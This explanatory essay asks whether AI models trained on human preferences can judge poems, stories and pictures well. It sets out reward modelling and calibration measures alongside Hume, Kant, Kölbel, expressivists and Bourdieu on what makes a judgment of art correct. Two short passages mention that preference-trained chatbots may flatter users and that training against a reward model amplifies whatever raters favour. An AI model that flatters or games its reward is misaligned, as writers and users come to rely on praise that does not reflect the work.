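# Can AI models trained on human preferences judge art well, and by what standard?

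## What is a preference-trained model, and what is it asked to judge?

A preference-trained model is an AI model that developers have trained on people's comparisons or ratings of items, so that it predicts what people prefer or produces it. Most chatbots and many image generators are trained this way. People now also use these models to score stories and pictures, advise authors, and provide scores that developers use to train other models. Whether a model can judge art well depends partly on its training and partly on what makes a judgment of art correct.

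Suppose a writer asks a chatbot which of two poems is better, and it answers "the first" and says it is 80% confident. It isn't clear what that 80% is a probability of. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on preference training, raises a similar case with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, and contrasts it with the question of who is president of the United States, which has a clear right answer.

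The model's 80% figure for the first poem could be the probability that this particular writer will prefer it, or that a randomly chosen reader will, which would make it a claim about most readers. It could also be a forecast of what good critics would choose, or the probability that the first poem is in fact better.

These readings can have different answers. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks for liking and 100 faces for attractiveness, then separated the taste that raters shared from each rater's private taste. Private taste made up 75% of the total for the artworks and 40% for the faces. If poems are like abstract art in this respect, an excellent forecast of what most readers will like is little help in predicting what this reader will like. Good critics may also disagree with most readers.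 "It is better" is a forecast of a group's verdict only if that verdict is what makes a poem better, which is one of several standards that philosophers have proposed. The choice of reading also determines which claims we would check to see whether the model is calibrated, meaning that the claims it gives a probability of 80% are true about 80% of the time.

### From choices to scores

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a language model that can follow instructions. Developers show people pairs of outputs for the same prompt and record which one each person picks. They train a reward model to predict those picks, then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

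A standard reward model is itself a language model with a small extra layer on the end, which turns a text into a single number, r. To connect the numbers to the picks, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. If poem A scores 2.39 and poem B scores 1.00, the gap is 1.39. Since e^(−1.39) is about 0.25, the probability that A is preferred is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, which is odds of four to one.

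Training penalizes the model for bad predictions. For each pair, the penalty is −log of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the model gave poem A a probability of 0.8 and the rater picked A, the penalty is −log 0.8, about 0.22. If the rater picked poem B, it is −log 0.2, about 1.61. Training adjusts the model only to reduce the average penalty across the dataset. The formula doesn't include merit, so a poem gets a high score when people in the data tended to choose poems like it, for whatever reason.

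Only the gap between the two scores affects the prediction, so the 2.39 is not a grade. Adding 100 to both scores would leave the probability at 80%. Zhao (2026) proves more generally, in *From Approximation to Emergence*, that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Two terrible poems can therefore produce an 80% prediction as easily as two masterpieces. In the training data, too, Lambert notes, the "chosen" text is often just better than the alternative the rater happened to see. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that scores are comparable only between items that similar training comparisons connect. A reward model trained only on comparisons between poems therefore has no basis for ranking a sonnet above a short story.

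The size of the gap is also easy to misread, because it tracks how reliably people choose one work over another rather than how much they love it. Suppose 99 readers in 100 find poem A slightly better than poem B. A model that fits those choices perfectly needs a gap of about 4.6. Now suppose two thirds of readers love a strange poem C and choose it over a merely competent poem D, while the other third can't stand C and choose D. The fitted gap is about 0.69, so the slight improvement gets a gap more than six times as large. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) objects that ordinary training ignores how strong each preference is, and proposes asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger. That would recover some of the lost information, but the information would still be about strength of preference.

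*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further assumptions behind the formula: preferences are transitive, one number determines them, and it doesn't matter who is choosing. The guide adds that real preferences often violate these assumptions. They are strong assumptions to make about art. If the model gives poem A an 80% chance of being preferred to poem B, and B an 80% chance against poem C, it must give A a 94% chance against C. But readers might prefer A to B for its music, B to C for its wit, and C to A for its substance, a pattern that a single score per poem can't represent.

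In the last step, the language model writes texts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring text more likely while penalizing drift from the starting model. Zhao shows that the ideal result multiplies each text's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the text's reward score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. At β = 1, the score gap of 1.39 multiplies poem A's probability relative to poem B's by four, and at β = 0.5 by sixteen. A moderate preference among raters can therefore become a strong habit in the model's writing. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the chosen and rejected texts (direct preference optimization), but that method also relies on the Bradley-Terry formula.

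### Kinds of model critic

The reward model just described outputs only a number. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the opacity of that single score among the design's main limitations. A writer would probably agree, since a poet can't learn from a score of 2.39 how to improve the second stanza.

Generative reward models give their verdict as text, and many write a critique or a chain of reasoning first. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) traces how developers have built them, first with careful prompting, then by fine-tuning on examples, and more recently with reinforcement learning against answers that a program can check. In mathematics, the checkable answer is a correct solution. For a poem, the obvious equivalent is a person's recorded choice, so a model that reasons before judging would still be trained to match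 human preferences.

The writer in the example is asking a chatbot, a general language model, for a verdict instead of using either of these. This practice is known as "LLM-as-a-judge". *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) classes it as the most common kind of generative reward model, but the difference matters here because the chatbot may never have been trained to judge poems and takes its instructions from a prompt. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt that tells the model to act as an impartial judge, weigh creativity among other qualities, and ignore the length and order of the answers.

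A numeric reward model's 80% is calculated from the gap between two scores, using the Bradley-Terry formula. A chatbot that replies "80%" generates that figure the same way it generates the rest of its reply, so the formula guarantees nothing about it. The chatbot has usually had its own preference training, on conversations where raters rewarded answers they liked, which is one reason to worry about flattery.

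Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested all of these on short stories in *LitBench*. They trained numeric reward models with the Bradley-Terry formula, and two versions of generative models, one that outputs only the letter A or B and one that reasons first. They also asked off-the-shelf language models to judge every pair in both orders, because such judges are known to favor a story based on its position. For every model, "accuracy" means agreement with Reddit's voters, measured by how often the model picked the story that had received more upvotes.

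### Where the choices come from

Preference data usually comes from paid raters. Lambert reports that professional workforces generate the data for the most popular language models, following detailed written instructions, and that even a small contract costs about $500,000. Paid raters also judge creative writing. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) uses a commercial dataset of about 120,000 comparisons for tasks such as writing poems and headlines, in which only one annotator made each choice and one other checked it.

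Some projects ask raters for something closer to criticism. For *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a test set of creative writing in English and Chinese, researchers trained 11 annotators for eight hours and had them score each piece from 0 to 3. A 3 meant the piece showed real creativity and style and was fit for publication, while a 2 meant it was competent but predictable. A pair entered the dataset only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the winner and the scores differed by at least one point. This rule makes the labels cleaner but excludes many of the close calls, where a critic's stated confidence would matter most.

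Ordinary users also supply choices, often without thinking of it as judging. The image generator Midjourney shows several pictures for each request, and Lambert notes that companies like Midjourney train on which one the user selects.

Upvotes are even easier to collect, but they are a noisier measure of preference. Fein and colleagues took stories from a Reddit forum where people write to a shared prompt. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose totals were within 25% of each other. They kept a pair only when the more popular story was posted later, so its lead couldn't come from having had more time to collect upvotes. The more popular story was still the longer one in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted popularity. That left 43,827 pairs for training. *StoryAlign* (2026) describes a set of 100,000 story pairs. About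 6,000 came from comparing upvotes, and the rest came from other methods, including prompt-based rewriting of stories.

Preferences can also be inferred from edits. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professionals had revised, and treated each edited version as better than its original. This avoids a problem they see in ordinary comparisons, where raters can't answer "neither" when both paragraphs are bad. It assumes that editing improves a text, which is reasonable but not certain when the editors are professionals.

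Finally, two papers use prizes and other honors to study quality, not to train a reward model. *Good Books are Complex Matters* (2024) sorts novels by college syllabi, a leading anthology, publishers' classics series, Nobel-winning authors, award long-lists and old bestseller lists. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) uses Pulitzer winners to examine the filter that picked "high-quality" text for GPT-3. Honors are an awkward fit for the Bradley-Terry formula, because a jury that gives one novel a prize has not compared it with every novel that didn't win.

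### Liking a work and judging it good

All of these sources record that someone favored one thing over another, but they differ in whether that person was saying what they liked or judging what was good. In Khor's example, a filmgoer calls *Citizen Kane* a brilliant work of art that is just not to their liking, which is not a contradiction. A philosopher on AskPhilosophers points out that one can also enjoy a film for a private reason, such as its being about philosophy graduate students who are vampires, and recognize that this is no basis for thinking it has much value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment*, Kant held that a person who calls a thing beautiful judges for everyone and demands agreement instead of merely expecting it, whereas a Reddit user who votes on a post makes no such demand.

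People can judge a picture's artistic value separately from how much they like it when asked. In *Subjective Ratings of Beauty and Aesthetics*, participants rated Western oil paintings separately for artistic value and liking. They rated classicist paintings highest on artistic value but liked impressionist paintings most. Two reward models trained on the two sets of ratings would rank the same paintings differently, though both would be faithful models of human preferences.

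The wording of the question matters a great deal, and raters interpret it differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions, culture, expertise and fatigue among the factors that shift preference labels. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that some answers express no preference at all, because raters make them up on the spot. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict flipped on 18.6% of prompts. Those verdicts concerned harmful content, so the figure doesn't carry over to poems, but a tired rater choosing between two poems seems at least as likely to make up an answer.

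There are other reasons why a model that predicts what pleases raters may not judge art well, even if the raters are attentive. Raters making quick comparisons may favor a poem whose appeal shows on a first reading, such as one with a neat rhyme or a warm ending, over a poem that needs three readings. If the best judges are a minority of the raters, a model fitted to everyone's choices will learn to favor the majority's preferences where the two groups disagree. Training a second model to earn high scores from the first then amplifies any feature that raters tend to choose, whether or not it has anything to do with quality.

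Preferences may still be a good guide, since people often like things because they are good. As part of their case, Fein and colleagues argue that tastes in creative work converge, because writing programs assign very similar reading lists and expert writers agree closely when they rank poetry and prose. But this evidence reflects the tastes of teachers and expert writers, while the labels in their dataset came from Reddit.

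## What could make an aesthetic judgment correct?

Reddit voters and writing teachers may prefer different stories, and when they do, a model can't agree with both. To decide which group a model ought to match, we need to know what makes one story better than another. The best-known attempt to answer that question is the philosopher David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757).

Hume starts with two beliefs that seem to conflict. The first is that beauty is a feeling in the person who looks or reads, not a quality of the thing itself. An opinion about a fact can be wrong because it refers to something outside the mind, but a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand people can feel differently about one poem and all be right. The second is that some verdicts are absurd. Anyone who thought John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, was Milton's equal would seem as wrong as someone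 who thought a molehill was as high as the peak of Tenerife.

Hume thought it absurd to consider John Bunyan, who wrote *The Pilgrim's Progress*, the equal of the essayist Joseph Addison. But most modern critics prefer Bunyan, as Robson points out in *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time*.

### The true judge

Hume's solution is that people are built to enjoy broadly the same things, but a great deal gets in the way. A man with a fever doesn't trust his palate, and a reader can have similar defects without knowing it. We should therefore look to the few people whose taste is in good order. He calls such a person a true judge, and gives five marks:

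- Delicacy is the ability to notice small qualities in a work, even when they are mixed with many others, and to feel pleasure or displeasure at them.
- Practice means long experience of an art. It also means going back to the same work, because a first reading is hurried and showy beauties soon pall.
- Comparison means knowing works of many kinds and degrees of merit. Someone who has heard only crude ballads has no way to tell that they are crude.
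- Freedom from prejudice means forgetting that the author is a friend or an enemy, and taking up the point of view of the audience the work was meant for.
- Strong sense is the ability to see how the parts of a work fit together and how well it achieves its purpose.

The joint verdict of such judges is the standard of taste. A paid rater who reads two poems once and clicks on one of them hardly fits this description.

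Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. Both say it is good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

Finding the key in the barrel proves that the kinsmen in Hume's story tasted something real. It doesn't prove that the leather made the wine worse, and a judge of poems has to be right about whether a feature makes the poem better or worse, as well as whether it is there. For art, Hume replaces the key with general rules, which critics derive from works that have pleased people in many countries and ages. If a critic shows you that a rule you already accept in other poems applies to this one, you have to admit that you missed something.

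### The test of time

The rules depend on knowing which works have pleased many people for a long time. Hume observes that Homer pleased people in Athens and Rome, and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later. Fashion or powerful friends can make a bad poet popular for a while, but foreigners and later generations have no such reason to praise him.

Robson also describes some less obvious distortions. In one experiment he cites, right-handed people tended to prefer paintings with the main interest on the right, and left-handed people preferred the opposite. In a leading music competition, the order of performance affected musicians' results, even though the order was random. Accidents like these can easily mislead a critic on a particular evening, but they are unlikely to explain several centuries of agreement.

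The argument depends on critics judging independently. Suppose a work starts with an even chance of being good, and the critical consensus in each of five eras has a 60% chance of being right about it. If critics in all five eras independently praise the work, the chance that it is good rises to about 88%. If critics in the last four eras only repeat the first era's opinion, it rises only to 60%. Real critics are somewhere in between. Robson accepts that they influence one another, but notes that later generations often reject what earlier ones praised.

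He also thinks that lasting admiration is good evidence that a work is excellent, but that its absence shows very little. Some works disappear before anyone can judge them, and critics have long undervalued others because of the artist's sex, race or class.

### Disagreement without fault

Hume allows two kinds of disagreement in which neither side has made a mistake. The first comes from temperament. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and some people will always prefer comedy to tragedy or plain writing to ornament. The second comes from the customs of an age or country. Readers warm more easily to characters who live as they do, and those used to other customs may need time to accept a princess who fetches her own water from the spring.

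Hume's tolerance doesn't extend to morals. If a poet depicts vicious behavior without showing disapproval, Hume counts it as a real flaw in the poem, and he finds this flaw even in Homer.

These two sources of difference mostly change how much people praise a work, so Milton still ranks above Ogilby. But they mean that "Is Ovid better than Horace?" may have no correct answer. *Hume's Standard of Taste* (2016) reports that Malcolm Budd sees no reason to expect two true judges to feel the same about a work, while James Shelley holds that true judges never disagree. Part of the dispute, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, is whether true judges are real people or perfect imaginary ones. Anyone testing a model has to use real critics, whose temperaments affect their judgments.

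### Is the definition circular?

Many philosophers have accused Hume of circular reasoning. Peter Kivy put the charge in three steps: good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are people with Hume's five qualities, and people with those qualities are the ones who approve good works. A developer would be reasoning in the same way if they picked expert raters by checking that they admire the right poems, then asked those raters which poems are the right ones.

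Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, defends Hume against the charge of circularity. Most of the qualities Hume requires of a good judge don't raise this problem. We can check people's good sense and freedom from prejudice without mentioning art, and practice and comparison only require a person to have studied enough works, good and bad. Delicacy is harder to defend, because it includes taking pleasure in the right things.

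Windsor's solution is to start with the test of time. We can identify some good works by their lasting and general admiration, without relying on any special group of critics. We can then draw rules from those works and use them to tell who has delicacy. For instance, a disciple's outstretched hand in Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus* is too large for its distance from the viewer. If a gallery visitor keeps noticing such things, and her companions agree each time that they had missed them, they have evidence that her taste is more delicate than theirs. This isn't proof, because an outsized hand may not be a fault in a cubist painting.

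Once we have found the true judges, they can weigh everything in a work and say how good it is overall, whereas a rule covers only a single fault or beauty. They can also assess a poem from last week, which time has not yet tested.

This answers the charge of circularity, but it relies on the test of time. Caravaggio is a difficult case for that test because he fell out of favor in the mid-seventeenth century and stayed there until the early twentieth, when the critic Roberto Longhi helped revive his reputation. Windsor replies that it doesn't matter who starts the admiration, as long as it becomes general and lasts. That seems right if Longhi drew people's attention to the paintings and they then came to love them for themselves. But if people mainly learned from critics and museums what they were supposed to admire, the public's approval only repeats the critics' verdict, and the argument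 is circular again.

Hume thinks a critic should have these five qualities because everyone values them. Windsor is not convinced, because the renowned critic Clement Greenberg avoided studying a painting before giving his verdict, and some dance music may be best appreciated drunk. Windsor suggests that there are many "worlds" of taste, each with its own principles and its own kind of good critic, who often needs to share the author's outlook. This makes Hume's theory easier to believe, but it means there is no single standard for all art.

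### Why care what true judges enjoy?

Jerrold Levinson thinks the real problem for Hume remains even if true judges exist and we can find them. A person who happily reads thrillers might still ask why it matters what these judges like, since the thrillers already give her pleasure and the judges' favorites don't.

*Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* (Riggle, 2013) outlines Levinson's answer. On this view, a work's value is its capacity to give rewarding experiences to people who can fully appreciate it. Masterpieces probably have a great deal of this capacity, because they have pleased people for so long and in such different places. Ideal critics can fully appreciate masterpieces, so their enthusiasm for other works suggests that those works are also very rewarding. The thriller reader therefore has a selfish reason to listen to these critics, because doing so may lead to better experiences.

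Kölbel (2020), in *The Judge-Dependence of Aesthetic and Moral Judgement*, helps locate a gap in this answer. If a song pleases you, you have a reason to play it again, but the fact that it would please an ideal judge gives you a reason only if you resemble that judge or have some reason to want the judge's preferences. Levinson's argument works only for readers who could come to love the masterpieces with practice.

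Even readers who could acquire a critic's taste might be worse off for it. Hume himself says that very inferior work is painful to people who know the best. Someone who trains their ear on Schubert may gain a great deal from a few hundred works but stop enjoying most of the music they hear in shops, films and at weddings. Critics have known both kinds of pleasure, but they may not be well placed to compare them, because they may no longer be able to enjoy the everyday music.

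Riggle (2015), in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, illustrates another loss with the example of Oliver, who loves Proust and Radiohead and feels that they are part of who he is. Oscar, an ideal critic, invites him to perfect his taste and gain access to all the beauty in the world. Oliver hesitates, and Riggle thinks he has good reason to, because a change in his sensibility could break his attachment to the works he loves. Levinson had a slightly different worry, that people with perfect taste would all have the same preferences. Riggle doesn't see why being unique should matter here, and says it wouldn't bother him if someone in every city shared his taste.

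*A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* builds on Levinson's work and holds that we want a standard so that we can predict which works will please us most. On that reading, a model trained on your past choices could easily predict better than the true judge. But the model would predict what pleases you now, whereas Levinson's critics are supposed to know what could please you after you had learned to appreciate it. Your past choices may contain little evidence about that.

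So Levinson gives many people a good reason to take critics' advice, but he doesn't show that a poem is better for a reader who will never enjoy it.

### Kant: agreement that no one can prove

Immanuel Kant, who read Hume's essay in translation, agreed that a judgment of beauty rests on pleasure. But he also thought that a person who makes such a judgment demands that others agree. People don't blame others for disliking olives, but Kant says, in a passage that Kölbel quotes, that a person who calls a thing beautiful blames others if they judge differently.

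The demand would be unreasonable if the pleasure were merely personal. Kant argues that the pleasure of beauty comes from mental capacities that everyone has, rather than from satisfying a desire of one's own, such as hunger or lust, so everyone is able to share it. He also thinks we must presuppose a "common sense", meaning a shared way of feeling. Riggle stresses that for Kant this is an ideal to aim at, not something a survey could find.

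Kant also holds that aesthetic judgments cannot be proved. No rule can establish that a poem is beautiful, and neither can a hundred people praising it. If 95% of readers preferred poem A, we would learn what they feel, but a judgment of beauty is about what everyone ought to feel. Kant's account fits the way people argue about art better than any theory based on counting votes. However, nobody could use it to mark a model's answers, since no observation could prove an answer wrong.

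### Kölbel: it depends on who is judging

Kölbel drops agreement as a condition of correctness. On his view, a person is correct to call a thing beautiful if and only if they would take aesthetic pleasure in it under favorable conditions. "Beautiful" then works a little like "my uncle", which different speakers can correctly apply to different men.

People can still be wrong on this view. A reader who is tired, distracted or annoyed with the author may dismiss a poem that would delight her on a better day. The view also allows for experts. Kölbel separates the skill of judging in line with one's own responses from the skill of detecting the features that cause people's responses. Sancho's kinsmen, who had the second skill, would be useful even to a drinker who likes the taste of leather.

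It is harder to explain on this view why preferring Ogilby to Milton is absurd. If Ogilby gives someone more pleasure under the best conditions, then that person judges correctly by Kölbel's definition. We can criticize the person's responses as bad taste, but we can't call the judgment incorrect.

Kölbel and Hume disagree most sharply about what it means when attentive readers differ. Kölbel thinks such differences are normal and don't show that anyone is a worse judge, while Hume usually suspects a defect in one of the readers. Leder and colleagues found that taste in abstract art is mostly private, which supports Kölbel's view, at least for that kind of art. Hume could reply that much of this variation might disappear among practiced critics, and researchers could test that.

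Kölbel's view also has the odd consequence that if a chatbot feels no pleasure, it could never be correct in calling a poem beautiful on its own behalf. We would have to treat its verdict as a prediction about someone who does feel pleasure.

### Expressivism: an invitation instead of a claim

Expressivists doubt that an aesthetic judgment is a belief. *Speculative Aesthetic Expressivism* (Robson and Sinclair, 2023) develops a version in which calling Holst's *The Planets* beautiful expresses a disposition to enjoy it and invites other people to enjoy it too. Robson and Sinclair suggest that people talk about art this way to find, explore and refine enjoyments they can share.

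The view is meant to explain a strange pattern in how people respond to disagreement. Suppose Arthur has listened carefully to *The Planets* and finds it beautiful, and then several musicologists tell him it is overwrought. Many philosophers think he may reasonably lose some confidence and listen again, but shouldn't simply adopt their verdict. If astronomers corrected him about the distance to Saturn, however, he should accept their figure at once. If people told him Lego wasn't fun, he would have no reason even to doubt himself.

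Earlier expressivists had trouble explaining all of this together. If Arthur is demanding that everyone agree with his judgment, then either he or the musicologists must be at fault. They outnumber him and are just as competent, so the fault is probably his, and he ought to switch after all. If he is only inviting agreement, nobody has to be at fault, and he seems to have no reason to lose confidence.

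Robson and Sinclair answer by looking at what the whole practice is for. If Arthur just repeated the musicologists' verdict, he couldn't say which passages were overwrought or help anyone else hear that they were. If he ignored the musicologists completely, he would lose a chance to find an enjoyment he could share with them. So it is sensible for him to listen again. Robson and Sinclair claim that expressivism can explain this pattern if people ought to behave this way, but they don't commit themselves to the view that people should.

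If expressivists are correct, a model's "80%" can't be the probability that its verdict matches a fact about the poem's merit. Robson and Sinclair suggest that a person's confidence in an aesthetic judgment is a matter of how willing they are to revise it. We could still count how often readers who followed a model's recommendation were glad they did, but that would measure the readers' responses.

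### Bourdieu: good taste as a mark of class

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu attacked the idea of the qualified critic on different grounds. In *Distinction* (1979), he drew on 1960s surveys of more than 1,200 people in France and found that taste closely followed education and social background. University teachers and artists were more likely to choose Bach's *The Well-Tempered Clavier*, while manual workers were more likely to choose *The Blue Danube*.

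Bourdieu argued that feeling at ease with difficult art takes free time, schooling and usually the right kind of childhood. People who have had these advantages come to see their ease as a natural gift, and schools and museums treat it as one. Good taste then helps to justify the social position that produced it. On this view, Hume's practice and comparison are habits that depend on these advantages, and "delicacy" is a flattering name for the result.

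Hume's own essay gives this some support. Hume was so sure that Addison was a better writer than Bunyan that he used the ranking as an example of something no sensible person could deny. Bunyan was a tinker with little schooling, while Addison went to Oxford and became a government minister.

Still, the social origin of a skill doesn't show that the skill is fake. For a long time only wealthy people could afford good telescopes, but the moons they saw were real. Robson makes a more specific reply about the canon, the body of works with an established reputation. Robson argues that privileged artists have had a better chance of entering it, but most of their works still failed to, so the ones that succeeded probably have merit. This is a fair defense of those works, but it assumes that the people who chose them could recognize merit, and it doesn't show that the chosen works are better than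 the ones critics kept out.

Zahrádka argues that the theory of the ideal critic lacks the kind of independent check we have for telescopes, and that it is either circular or relies on a particular social practice. If that is right, critics' verdicts are still worth predicting, but we should describe them as the verdicts of a particular group.

### Four standards for a model

Kant's view and expressivism don't provide a way to grade a model's answers, but the other arguments leave four standards that could. To see how they differ, we can adapt Hume's unlucky example and imagine that someone in 1757 asked a model whether Addison or Bunyan was the better writer, and that it answered "Addison".

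If the standard is a broad public, the better writer is the one most of that public would choose. The model was wrong if most English readers of the time would have picked Bunyan, even though the critics disagreed. Those readers quite possibly would have, because *The Pilgrim's Progress* was one of the most widely read books in the country. By the same standard, a model that ranked Ogilby above Milton would be right if most of the public did the same.

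If the standard is the joint verdict of qualified critics, it doesn't matter how many ordinary readers prefer Bunyan. The answer "Addison" matched the educated opinion that Hume relied on. Whether it was an error depends on whether those critics were qualified, and a modern critic might say they were prejudiced against Bunyan because he was a tinker. When qualified critics disagree because of temperament, they have no joint verdict, so a model that calls either writer simply better makes a different kind of error.

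If the standard is lasting admiration, the model's judgment was a forecast, and so far it looks like a bad one, though it took generations to find out. Robson points out that this test works in only one direction, so some errors are much easier to establish than others. If people still love a poem in three hundred years, a model that dismissed it was clearly wrong, but the fact that everyone has forgotten a poem doesn't show that a model was wrong to praise it, because good work can be lost or ignored.

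The last standard is a named group or person, and the model claims only that a work is good for them. If the question is whether Addison or Bunyan is the better writer, the right answer is "Addison" for Hume but "Bunyan" for a reader who gave both a fair try and got more from Bunyan. The opinions of critics or posterity are irrelevant unless the person asked about them. A model can also go wrong by answering for a different group from the one it names, for example if it tells a poet what "readers" will think when its training data came from paid annotators.

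## What does calibration mean when good judges disagree?

We can define calibration exactly once we name the group of judges that a model's claim is about, which we call the reference population. For a pair x of poems A and B, let p*(x) be the share of the reference population that prefers B. If 70% of the group prefers B, then p*(x) is 0.7, and a judge picked at random from the group has a 70% chance of choosing B. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition for AI judges in general.

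Now let p be the model's stated probability that a judge will choose B, and let Y be 1 if the judge does and 0 if not. The model is calibrated if, for every value c that it states,

E[Y | p = c] = c

For example, judges should choose B in 80% of the pairs where the model said 80%.

A model that outputs p*(x) for every pair is calibrated, but a calibrated model can be wrong about every pair, because calibration only concerns averages. Suppose a model gives B an 80% chance of being preferred in each of 50 pairs. In 25 of them the poems rhyme and every reader prefers B. In the other 25 they don't rhyme, and only 60% of readers prefer B. The average is 80%, so the model is calibrated, but its estimate is 20 points too low for the rhyming pairs and 20 points too high for the rest. A magazine that prints only free verse would find the model overconfident. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning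 with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) makes the general point that calibration holds for a particular population and a particular mix of comparisons, and may fail when the mix changes.

### One model, two sets of judges

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, we sort the predictions into bins by stated probability and find the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and how often judges really chose B. We then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more pairs:

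ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |stated probability in bin b − observed frequency in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of pairs in bin b and N is the total number of pairs.

In an invented example, a model compares 100 pairs of poems. It gives poem B an 80% chance of being preferred in 50 pairs and a 50% chance in the other 50. One randomly chosen lay judge and one randomly chosen expert vote on each pair. The lay judges choose B in 40 of the 50 pairs where the model gave it an 80% chance, and in 25 of the 50 where it gave a 50% chance. These frequencies match the model's probabilities exactly, so its expected calibration error (ECE) on the lay votes is 0.

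The experts choose B in 20 of the 50 pairs where the model gave B an 80% chance, which is 40% of them, and in 25 of the 50 pairs where it gave B a 50% chance. The model is off by 40 percentage points on half of the pairs and by nothing on the other half, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two, 0.20.

The same predictions about the same poems are therefore perfectly calibrated for the lay judges and badly miscalibrated for the experts. Changing every 80% to 40% would fix the calibration for the experts but ruin it for the lay judges. If we combine the two groups, someone still has to choose the mix, because the right figure for those 50 pairs is 60% if half of the judges are experts and 48% if four in five are.

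Measuring calibration requires choosing a standard first, and the measurement can't tell us which standard to choose. When a developer reports that an AI critic has an expected calibration error of zero, we learn that its probabilities match somebody's choices, but we still need to know whose choices they were.

### Calibrated but uninformative

A model can also be calibrated while providing almost no information about individual poems. In the example, the lay judges chose B in 65 of the 100 pairs. A model that gives B a 65% chance in every pair is perfectly calibrated to them, but its predictions don't distinguish close contests from easy wins. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, describes a similar case of a spam filter that assigns every email the same probability of being spam.

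The Brier score can reveal this problem. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the model's predicted probability that the judge chooses B, and y is 1 if the judge chose B and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. When the model gives B an 80% chance and the judge chooses B, the penalty is 0.2², or 0.04. When the judge chooses A, it is 0.8², or 0.64. With 40 votes for B and 10 for A, the average is 0.16. A prediction of 50% always gives a penalty of 0.25, so the model's overall score is 0.205 against the lay judges. Against the experts, it is 0.325.

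The score splits into three parts, which Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, sets out as follows:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution measures how much the observed frequency varies across the model's predictions. Uncertainty is the variance of the votes, which the model can't change. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every strictly proper score has the same kind of split. A score is strictly proper if a forecaster does best on average only by stating the true probability.

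| Model | Judges | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 50% | Lay | 0 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.2275 | 0.2050 |
| Always 65% | Lay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |
| 80% or 50% | Expert | 0.20 | 0.0800 | 0.0025 | 0.2475 | 0.3250 |
| Always 65% | Expert | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.2875 |

Scored against the lay judges, the model that varies its predictions beats the model that always says 65% because of its resolution, so it has learned something about lay taste. Scored against the experts, it loses. Its resolution for the experts is also tiny, which means that it has learned almost nothing about their taste and that correcting its confidence wouldn't help much. If we changed each 80% to 40%, its score would improve to 0.245, only slightly better than the 0.2475 of a model that said 45% every time.

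### Doubt and disagreement

Even when we know the reference population, a prediction of 50% is ambiguous, because it can reflect either disagreement among readers or the model's uncertainty about what they prefer. A model could reasonably predict 50% when comparing a difficult experimental poem with a conventional one if it has good evidence that readers split evenly over such pairs. It could also reasonably predict 50% for two ghazals in a language it processes poorly, even if every qualified reader would prefer the same one, because it can't determine which one that is.

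An extra vote shows the difference. Suppose the model assigns a 100% probability to p* being 0.5 for the experimental poem, and equal probabilities to p* being 0.9 or 0.1 for the ghazals. Then one reader votes for B in each case. The prediction for the experimental poem should stay at 50%, because the vote doesn't change the estimate of p*. For the ghazals, the probability that p* is 0.9 should rise to 90%, so the chance that the next reader also chooses B rises from 50% to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

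Statisticians call the disagreement among judges aleatoric uncertainty and the model's ignorance about the judges epistemic uncertainty. Before anyone votes, the variance of the next vote is 0.25 for both the experimental poem and the ghazals. All of the experimental poem's variance comes from disagreement, while the ghazals' variance is 0.09 from disagreement and 0.16 from ignorance. A model that correctly predicts an even split has made no mistake, even though the judges disagree. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, sums up this idea as "disagreement is not error" and makes the same kind of split with entropy, another measure of uncertainty.

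If the model can't predict which ghazal critics would judge better, the writer should ask someone who reads the language. But if readers are split over the experimental poem, more opinions won't help, and the writer has to decide which readers to write for. A useful AI critic would therefore report both the estimated share of readers who would prefer a poem and the uncertainty in that estimate.

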